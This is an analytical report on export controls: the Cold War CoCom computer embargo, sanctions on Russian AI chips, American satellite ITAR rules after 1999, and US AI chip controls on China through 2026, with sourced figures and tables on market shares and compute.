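Britain's recovery depended on Indian cotton, a substitute that was already on sale and whose supply could expand quickly. It rose from 680,500 bales in 1857 to almost 1.9 million in 1866. AI developers have no comparable substitute for Nvidia's chips, because Huawei makes far fewer and new fabs take years to build. The effect of China's rare earth restrictions also depends on how fast the supply of substitutes can grow.

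If developers cannot easily replace the missing chips, the theory predicts that they will look for ways to use fewer. Better algorithms are one way, and they can spread faster than new factories, much as British mills could alter a carding machine sooner than engineers could design a new gin. But rivals can copy algorithms. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a method that halves the compute needed to train a model, an American laboratory with ten times as many chips can use it too and still have ten times the effective compute.

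## Computer embargoes on the Soviet Union and Russia

For four decades during the Cold War, Western governments restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union to keep advanced technology from a rival. The Soviet Union fell far behind the United States in computing. Since 2022, sanctions have cut Russia off from the chips used to train AI models, and Russian developers admit that they are behind. It is not obvious how much of either gap the restrictions caused, because both economies had other reasons to lag.

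### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950 and disbanded in March 1994. Its members were the United States, Canada, Japan and most of Western Europe. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement, so it could not punish a member that ignored its decisions. At first the United States had leverage because its aid to Western Europe far exceeded what the region earned from trade with the East. By 1955 that trade was worth more than the aid.

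CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses. Computers were on the industrial list. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to request an exception, and every other member had to agree.

The rules for computers used a measure of speed called the processing data rate. In the early 1970s, the White House memorandum *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries* raised the limit for the easiest American export procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. In 1984 CoCom agreed on a ceiling of 48 million but tightened its controls on designs and blueprints, according to the news report *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. The ceiling in effect banned exports of faster mainframes, the large computers that served whole organisations. A fixed limit covers more products every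 year as computers improve, so governments have to keep raising it or accept a stricter embargo.

CoCom granted most requests for exceptions. In 1977 it refused only 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. Computers accounted for between half and two-thirds of the value of approved exceptions from 1973 to 1977. But the low refusal rate understates how strict the controls were, because governments often settled difficult cases in private and companies had little reason to apply for a sale they expected Washington to block.

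Computers also reached the Soviet bloc despite the embargo. Only the United States controlled the resale of its goods after export, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions* describes dummy companies that bought computers legally in the West and smuggled them into Russia. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, notes that several Soviet bloc countries legally bought small and medium-sized IBM computers, along with the software, and could take part in IBM's main user group.

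### From a two-year lag to a seven-year lag

The table compares when similar machines appeared. The dates in the first three rows come from Goodman, and the rest come from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985).

| Type of machine | Western example | Soviet example | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First computer with a stored program | EDSAC, 1949 | MESM, 1951 | 2 |
| Mass-produced transistor computer | IBM 1400 series, 1960 | M-220, 1964 | 4 |
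| Medium-sized computer with integrated circuits | RCA Spectra 70/45, 1965 | Several, 1972–73 | 7–8 |
| Family of compatible mainframes | IBM System/360 | Ryad-1 | 7–8 |
| Next family of mainframes | IBM System/370 | Ryad-2 | 7–8 |
| Supercomputer | Cray-1, 1976 | None by late 1984 | More than 8 |

The Soviet Union started close to the frontier in computing. It was the first country in continental Europe to build a stored-program computer and the third in the world to put a computer into serial production. But Soviet institutions wanted computers mainly for scientific calculations, while American companies discovered that businesses would buy them to keep records. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series in about four years, while Soviet factories took about 15 years to build perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and M-220, their most important models. Goodman argues that the Soviet military could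 have had better computers sooner if it had asked for them, so the gap at this stage was partly a choice.

In the 1960s Soviet economic growth slowed, and the military began to worry about the American lead. Soviet leaders decided they needed an upward-compatible family, a range of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. A growing factory could then buy a larger computer without rewriting its software. The first attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and poorly suited to record-keeping. Soviet factories probably made no more than 1,000 Ural-10 computers between 1965 and 1972. By 1970, IBM had made more than 35,000 computers in its own compatible family, the System/360.

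The Soviet Union announced a second attempt in 1967 and then recruited its Eastern European allies. The new computers were officially called the Unified System, or ES series, but most people called them Ryad, Russian for "row". Some participants wanted an original design out of national pride, but East Germany was already copying the IBM System/360, and its approach won because so much IBM software was available. IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars writing it.

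Ryad engineers built their computers from their own components but used the same instructions and connections between major units as IBM, so that IBM programs would run. The first Ryad model appeared in 1971, but the factory took it back for redesign within two months. Two years later, customers could order only about half of the promised printers, disk drives and other attachments. Goodman estimated that the copy took as long to develop as IBM's original.

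These delivery dates alone understate the lag because they don't reflect how many computers each side made or how well they worked. To account for this, the CIA added about four years to its estimate for mainframes, for a total of 11 or 12. Its estimates for other products were three to five years for memory chips, four to six for microprocessors and about ten for magnetic disks.

### Embargo, copying or planning

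ChinaTalk argues that CoCom "worked", and there is some evidence that the embargo contributed to the Soviet lag. CoCom kept the fastest Western mainframes out of ordinary trade. The CIA also thought the Soviet Union could narrow some gaps, at least temporarily, if it bought complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan.

But buying a factory did not always help. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan that made plated-wire memory, which withstands radiation well. The plant had a capacity of 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The CIA report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. The Soviet Union also missed out on knowledge by restricting its own specialists' travel, and its secrecy kept what they did learn from spreading between institutes.

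Western European companies had full access to American technology but still struggled to compete with American computer makers. Ending the embargo would therefore probably not have made the Soviet Union a leading producer, although its factories and offices could have bought better computers. East Germany and Hungary also had planned economies and faced the same embargo, but their computer industries were in some ways more sophisticated than the Soviet Union's. Goodman suggests that closer contact with the West was one of the main reasons.

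The decision to copy IBM is another possible cause of the lag. Copying guarantees some delay because the original has to come first. But the Soviet Union was already several years behind when it chose to copy, and its more independent designs did no better. The BESM-6, a scientific computer from 1965, was much less powerful than the slightly older American CDC 6600. The lag in mainframes then held at seven to eight years through two generations of the Ryad copies, so copying may have stopped the gap from widening, though it could not close it.

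Central planning explains more of the evidence. Planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many processors it made, so managers neglected peripherals, repairs and new models. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. One institute in Uzbekistan put its Ryad computer in a room without air conditioning, where it kept overheating. The institute's machines ran three hours a day instead of the expected 15. More imported computers would not have solved these problems.

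The CIA's list of causes of the Soviet lag includes rigid planning, secrecy, weak incentives and officials' fear that citizens would use computers against the state, but not the embargo. The omission is weak evidence by itself because the report was meant to assess Soviet technology, not Western policy, but it is consistent with Goodman's account. Planning was probably the main cause of the lag, and the embargo probably made it worse for users who needed the most powerful machines.

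The embargo also left Soviet computer makers with little competition from IBM at home, much as Napoleon's blockade protected French spinners. But Soviet planners told each factory whom to supply, so a factory gained few customers by making a better computer.

### Sanctions on Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions cut off its supply of advanced chips. In a November 2026 Reuters report, *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*, Bryanski says that American sanctions have halted imports of the American-made chips needed to train AI models. Russia makes no advanced chips, and its supercomputers run on Nvidia chips from before the war. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* reports that Russian chipmakers hope to reach a 65-nanometre process by 2030, which would put them about 25 years behind the frontier.

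Some sanctioned trade continues through third countries, but specialised equipment is harder to reroute than oil. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates that 90–95% of the Russian seaborne crude affected by sanctions found other buyers. For machinery and specialised inputs, it says only that a minority was rerouted. Reliable figures are hard to find for how many AI chips reached Russia and how much extra the buyers paid. Rerouted hardware is also risky because, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026), servers without official support may need complete replacement if they break down.

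Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the developer of its flagship AI model, GigaChat, has tried to buy chips from China. In May 2026 its chief executive, German Gref, said he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. But Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) notes that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were also rushing to order Huawei's best chips. A person familiar with Gref's talks told Reuters that the talks were inconclusive.

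Russia could also rent computing power abroad. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian data centres in 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use foreign data centres if the security services agree. In neighbouring Kazakhstan, the financial group Freedom Holding is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and the country's president has told Russian technology companies they are welcome. But Freedom's founder has cut his business ties with Russia, and neither Sberbank nor its rival Yandex has said whether it will move services abroad. The order is also small. At the usual eight chips per server, it comes to at most 2,400 chips, which would provide well under 1% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

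Gref says that Russian models are about six months behind Chinese ones, and Chinese ones another six months behind American ones. Anton Frolov, who runs Sberbank's generative AI work, gave the same figures in October 2026, according to Feshchuk (2026), in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*. These are Sberbank's estimates of its own position and may be too favourable. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a 12-month lag implies that Russian developers have about a ninth of the leaders' effective compute, which would be a lot for a country that cannot easily buy current chips.

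Russia may make up some of the difference by following others. Frolov said that being behind lets Sberbank develop models with far fewer resources. Many Russian companies use foreign models directly. Kommersant reports that customers of the main Russian cloud platforms increased their use of language models from abroad several-fold in 2026, mostly open-weight Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. According to Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), the state oil company Rosneft has called it technically impossible to require that only Russian companies develop and train AI models and that they use Russian data.

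Gref and Frolov both blame the lag mainly on a lack of chips. Sberbank has an interest in that explanation, because the alternative is that its own work is worse. Putin has also cited shortages of electricity and power lines, which Russia would still face if the sanctions ended.

### Controls on a country already behind

A country that is behind can borrow from the leaders, who often find it hard to prevent. The Soviet bloc could get IBM's software from thousands of customers around the world, and Russian companies can download Chinese open-weight models. Sanctions on chips still matter, because every query to a model uses compute. Russia may therefore have access to models close to the Chinese frontier but be unable to run them for as many people or train equally good ones itself.

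The shortage also tends to hurt users the embargo was not aimed at. The CIA judged that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed only small numbers, but that other users would face shortages and delays. Because a government that controls scarce chips can give them to its army first, an embargo meant to weaken a military may do more harm to hospitals and factories.

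Allied cooperation matters most when several countries can supply the same product. In July 1978 President Jimmy Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. A French company eventually won the contract, so Sperry-Univac lost the sale but Tass could still buy a computer. The United States had more control over the fastest computers because American companies were often the only suppliers.

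The United States had to accept weaker controls to get its allies to cooperate. According to the historian Frank Cain in *Computers and the Cold War*, it let Britain sell slower computers to the East to keep Britain engaged in CoCom. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because France and others would not acknowledge it publicly.

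The sanctions on Russia have a larger gap, because China has not joined them and makes AI chips. Huawei's full order book appears to be the limit on Sberbank's purchases. Western controls on China probably reduce Russia's supply as well, because they keep Huawei's manufacturer from buying the most advanced lithography machines. If Huawei learns to make many more chips than Chinese companies want, Russia could buy the surplus even if every Western government keeps its sanctions.

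## American satellite export rules after 1999

After 1999, American satellite makers lost business to European rivals, much as Sperry-Univac had lost the Tass contract to a French company. Congress had put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, mainly to keep rocket technology from China. Within a few years, the American share of satellite manufacturing had fallen by a third, and European companies were advertising satellites without American parts. Executives and officials often cite the episode as proof that export controls hurt the country that imposes them. But the American share recovered while the rules were still in force, so they were probably not the only cause of the fall.

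### How satellites became munitions

The United States keeps two lists of products that may need an export licence. The State Department controls weapons on the Munitions List, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department controls dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under looser rules. Commercial satellites were on the Munitions List for most of the period from 1976 to 1996, when the government moved communications satellites to the Commerce list to reduce the burden on industry.

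In 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket failed at launch, destroying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would insure more Chinese launches, so engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes joined a committee that reviewed China's findings. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the committee pointed out two other possible causes, and the Defense Department concluded that it had very likely led China to the right one. Rockets that launch satellites share technology with ballistic missiles, so Congress treated the advice as a leak of military technology and returned commercial satellites and all their parts to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999.

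The new rules addressed the violations indirectly. Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, which the companies' satellite licence had never covered.

### The licence burden

The change also affected buyers outside China. Under Commerce rules, a foreign manufacturer can usually re-export a product without American permission if controlled American parts make up less than 25% of its value. The Munitions List has no such threshold, so a French company that put $100,000 of American parts into a $100 million satellite needed American permission to sell it to Brazil. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) notes that no other spacefaring country controlled all commercial satellites as munitions.

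The State Department refused only about 1% of applications, but companies had to wait. An American company needed an approved agreement before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and approval took 52 days on average in 2003 and 106 days in 2006. Compliance cost the industry about $49 million a year. The largest contractors spent the equivalent of about 1% of their foreign sales on it, while the smallest suppliers spent 6–8%.

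The law also required government monitoring, at the companies' expense, when a satellite went abroad for launch, unless the launch was in a NATO country or another major allied country. Some of this effort was misdirected. In Russia, the manufacturer had to keep guarding the table that had held the satellite after workers moved the satellite onto the rocket. Yet the law did not require monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

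### Satellites without American parts

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line. Buyers did not have to wait for an American licence and could use China's cheap Long March rockets. A Chinese rocket first launched one of these satellites in April 2005. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an American executive complained that foreign competitors could use the Long March and his company could not.

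European component makers also benefited. American companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the European Space Agency had directed European firms to non-American suppliers and funded the development of competing parts. Over a third of the companies in the laboratory's survey said ITAR-free products had affected their business.

But the best-selling ITAR-free satellite, the Spacebus 4000, turned out to contain controlled American parts. According to Hoffner, several American suppliers had failed to get export licences, and the US government later fined one of them, Aeroflex. By 2013 Thales had abandoned its ITAR-free satellites. European companies could build a competitive satellite, but building one without any American parts was harder than advertised.

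### What the market-share figures count

By the most widely repeated figures, the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue, commercial and government combined, was 63% before the rules and 41% or 42% afterwards. The figures come from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which took them from the Satellite Industry Association, a trade body. The laboratory gives 42% for 2002–06 in one place and 41% for 2002–05 in another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), a Commerce Department survey, repeated the 41% without adding newer data.

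Other counts show smaller or larger falls. In the trade-magazine column *Common Ground*, Mowry (2000) counted new contracts for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator.

| What the figure counts | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
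| The same, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| New contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) | Mowry |

According to an article in Breaking Defense, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the American share of "space commerce" fell from about 70% to under 30% by 2008. The Air Force Research Laboratory put the American share of the world market for space products and services at about 60% in 2007, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

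The revenue figures are also a poor guide to when the decline began. The trade association records revenue in the year of launch, and Hoffner says that a satellite often takes at least three years from order to launch. Much of the revenue for 1996–98 therefore came from satellites that customers had ordered while the Munitions List still applied. Customers had also ordered many of the satellites launched in 1999–2001 before the rules changed. Yet the American share had already fallen to 52% in those years, completing about half of its eventual drop.

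Contracts respond faster, and Mowry's count suggests that customers turned away from American makers soon after the change. However, satellite orders are few and large, so seven months of orders is a small sample.

The recovery is also evidence against blaming the rules alone for the decline. Hoffner found that the American share of revenue was close to its pre-1999 level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013. The share might have been higher under looser rules, but the rules did not prevent American companies from winning back the market.

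### Other reasons for the fall

The end of the telecoms boom may explain part of the fall in the American share of satellites launched. In the late 1990s American companies built most of the satellites for large low-orbit constellations such as Iridium and Globalstar. Both operators then went bankrupt, and a third, Teledesic, cancelled its plans. The American share fell by 19 percentage points among all commercial communications satellites launched, but by only ten among geostationary satellites. The end of the constellations may therefore account for about half of the fall in the American share. It does not explain the rest, and world revenue from satellite manufacturing stayed at around $10 billion a year throughout.

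European governments also invested directly in the commercial side of their satellite companies, while American government money mostly went to military and civil programmes. European manufacturers introduced three new satellite platforms in the five years before 2007, but American manufacturers had introduced none since 1999. Europe had its own reasons for this spending, including jobs and a navigation system independent of the American one. Hoffner asks why, if American controls were the main motive, Europe did not invest more in the 1980s, when satellites were also on the Munitions List.

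Exchange rates probably helped European satellite makers at first. The euro lost about 30% of its value against the dollar between January 1999 and October 2000, which made European satellites cheaper for customers who paid in dollars. The euro had regained its starting value by 2003 and kept rising until 2008. Given the delay between order and launch, these changes fit both the fall in the American share and its later recovery.

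American rocket makers had a similar decline, from 40% of the international commercial launch market in 1996–2000 to 20% in 2002–06, but the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes it mainly to price competition and the end of the constellation launches.

### The reviews and the reversal of 2014

The government surveyed the industry twice. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's survey, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in sales to ITAR licensing problems between 2003 and 2006. This was about 1% of the industry's total revenue but equal to about 17% of its foreign sales. A later survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security produced an estimate of between $988 million and $2 billion in lost sales for 2009–12. In that survey, 336 organisations said they had avoided exporting products under ITAR, and 128 said export controls had helped to create foreign competitors.

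These are companies' own estimates, and exporters had an interest in blaming the rules. Confusion also caused some of the losses. One company turned down a Canadian satellite supplier's order for magnets because it could not work out whether they needed a licence. Still, many respondents independently described the same behaviour by foreign buyers, including requests to leave ITAR-controlled equipment out of bids.

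The Departments of Defense and State had less reason to exaggerate the harm to exporters. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications to send satellite parts to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions, and 0.3% were refused or sent back as incomplete. The two departments concluded that keeping widely available satellites on the Munitions List gave "no noticeable benefit to national security". They did not want to abolish the controls, because even an ordinary communications satellite could give a country with little space experience a basic military capability.

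Since 1999 the law had prevented the president from moving satellites from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. Congress restored that power in early 2013, and the change took effect in November 2014. Communications satellites, less capable imaging satellites and thousands of types of parts moved to the Commerce list, and exporters could send many of them to close allies without a licence. Satellites with specifically military functions stayed on the Munitions List.

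Congress kept the ban on China. A European satellite with a single specially designed American connector still needs an American licence before it can go to China, and the government's policy is to refuse it. Hoffner argues that the ban, falling military budgets and record commercial satellite revenue made the reform politically possible.

### What China lost

China lost the business of launching American satellites, which had included seven of the 21 launches for Iridium's first constellation. It also lost contact with the engineers who came with the satellites. Losing that contact may have mattered more, because the Departments of Defense and State judged that expert advice helps a country more than taking apart equipment it has bought. It is unclear how much this slowed China's development of rockets and missiles, and Hoffner lists the country's pace of development as a subject for further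 research.

China could still get satellites under the rules. According to an essay in The Space Review, Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to American rules and bought European ones instead. China was also developing its own satellites, and in 2000 it launched the first test satellite for its BeiDou navigation system. By 2008, Via Satellite described the country as firmly established in the world satellite and launch business.

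The clearest shift in market share was therefore from the United States to Europe, which the rules were not meant to cause. The market-share figures cannot show whether the American lead over China grew or shrank, because they do not measure what China would have achieved with American help.

### When a control costs the exporter its lead

An export control is more likely to backfire when foreign companies already sell close substitutes. European satellites were good enough for customers to switch within a year or two, although the satellites' dependence on American parts limited this switching. Nvidia's AI chips are much harder to replace because Huawei's are slower and far scarcer. Controls on AI chips would become more likely to backfire if Huawei or another foreign company could make comparable chips in large numbers.

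Export controls work less well when allies do not join them. The United States was alone in treating every commercial satellite as a munition, so European companies could supply the customers it discouraged. Allies such as the Netherlands and South Korea hold several of the chokepoints for AI chips. While those governments cooperate, the chip controls are stronger than the satellite rules were, but American licences alone could not make up for the loss of their support.

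Export controls can also reduce the revenue that pays for research, though this effect was probably small for satellites. The American space industry spent about 5% of its sales on research and development, so the $588 million a year that companies said they lost to licensing would have paid for about $29 million of research. Actual research spending was $2.2 billion. Even if the rules caused the entire $2.4 billion fall in yearly satellite revenue, the lost research would come to about $120 million. Small suppliers were more vulnerable because they spent a larger share of their sales on research.

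Lost Chinese revenue matters less to chip companies while factories are full, because other customers will buy the chips. If factories had spare capacity, each refused sale would be more likely to reduce the money available for the next generation of chips.

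## US chip controls and China's supply of computing power, 2022–2026

The United States restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022. China could not turn to another foreign supplier, as satellite buyers had, because chipmakers in Taiwan and elsewhere relied on American technology that Washington could also restrict. Chinese companies still bought weaker chips that the rules allowed, smuggled in banned ones and rented computing power abroad. From 2025, China's own government also restricted what its companies could buy.

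### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The TPP threshold is lower for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of silicon. According to IFP, a chip with a density above 5.92 is controlled if its TPP is above 1,600. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, but its density was low enough for Nvidia to sell it to China without a licence until April 2025.

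TPP matters most for training models. Running them often depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves on and off the chip. The controls limit both TPP and memory bandwidth, as McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

Other rules make it harder for China to produce its own AI chips. Chinese fabs cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines or most of the advanced deep ultraviolet machines one step below them. But in October 2025, most Chinese buyers could still order an ASML machine that could make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100 in 2020. The United States has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024.

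American law applies to many chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad can need an American licence if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. TSMC may therefore need American permission to supply a Chinese chip designer.

A manufacturer can still misidentify its customer. Huawei reportedly got TSMC to make 2.9 million logic dies through 2024 despite the restrictions. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that chipmakers must perform. They must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise or an approved company designed it.

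Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence for advanced chips even when they take delivery abroad. BIS repeated this rule in guidance on 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) links the guidance to questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

### Weaker chips for the Chinese market, 2022–2025

Nvidia responded to each new limit by designing a chip that fell just below it. The table uses figures from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses company filings and Epoch AI's data to count China's purchases.

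| Period | Main Nvidia chips on legal sale to China | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips but about the same arithmetic speed. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023.

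Nvidia then designed the H20, which has unusually fast memory but only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. That low speed made legal computing power expensive for China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s that added up to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. The H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed, cost $40,000–55,000 in May 2025. Comparing the chips by arithmetic speed undervalues the H20 in one respect, because it may be better than the H100 at running trained models.

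In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, this left companies in countries such as Singapore free to buy advanced chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence, but in July it told Nvidia that sales could resume. That autumn, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and of another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. They did not make their reasons clear, but they may have wanted to create demand for Chinese chips or to press the US government to allow sales of better American ones.

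### Two governments limit the H200

On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell.

A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced near-automatic refusal of export licences with case-by-case review for chips below certain limits. Compute Law Blog gives these limits as a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualified, but the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia was considering for China, would have exceeded the first limit with a TPP of about 30,000. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters also had to arrange independent testing in the United States and certify that American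 buyers had enough chips. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

The US chipmakers Nvidia and AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable chips to Chinese companies. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000.

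Few H200 chips reached China at first. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. The American review was slow, and Beijing was also restricting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China had begun to approve individual deliveries by August. Each company had to keep most of the chips it could buy under its American licence outside mainland China.

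Bargaining alone does not easily explain Beijing's behaviour. In late 2025, McGuire called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese companies were so short of chips. But Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington offered the much better H200. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but it may also have been willing to accept less computing power in the short term in return for a stronger domestic industry.

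Nvidia's sales to China then rose briefly. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there. On 17 November, its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Kress gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of sales to China, had resigned the week before. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) links his departure to scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia said it had stopped these sales despite holding approvals, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions. A new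 chief executive could therefore try to resume sales.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip in another country. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. On 16 November, BIS released a rule restricting such rentals, effective three days later.

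According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the capacity of about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies if a data centre that already has the chips later starts using them for Chinese customers.

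A customer could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but this would be a poor way to train a large model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, which are about as fast at arithmetic as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 760 chips. Frontier developers in 2026 use much more compute, so the threshold seriously hinders training but would still let a Chinese company serve some customers.

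The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show on a social network. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers might divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need a licence if the exporter reports the transaction.

BIS may not have the authority to regulate remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill that would have given it this power, apparently because it thought the law had to change. Enforcement will also take time, because data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November) to obtain a licence.

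The following week, the government added Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to a trade blacklist. Reuters reported on 26 November that Congress might also include the Chip Security Act in a defence bill it expected to pass in December. Versions of the act would require AI chips to verify their location, a requirement Nvidia opposes.

### How much of the world's compute China has

Published estimates of China's share of AI compute range from about 5% to about 14%, largely because they count different things. ChinaTalk's count lists each source of supply separately, which makes it possible to compare the estimates. The shares in the table are sums of ChinaTalk's median estimates divided by 20 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's approximate figure for the leading AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

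| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2.3% |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 1,161,000 | 5.8% |
| Other Chinese chips | 203,000 | 1,364,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1,816,000 | 9.1% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2,842,000 | 14.2% |

Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones, so it corresponds to the second row. ChinaTalk counts everything and puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's compute, although 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh.

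Epoch AI has also used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 had gone to China and 72% to the United States. The Chinese figure is close to the fourth row, perhaps because customs records include some smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But the customs estimate, published in October 2026, covers a different period from the fourth row, so the match may be partly coincidence.

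Chinese AI chips are also partly foreign. IFP notes that every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. China had stockpiled both before the rules tightened, so it cannot easily repeat part of the supply that the table counts as domestic.

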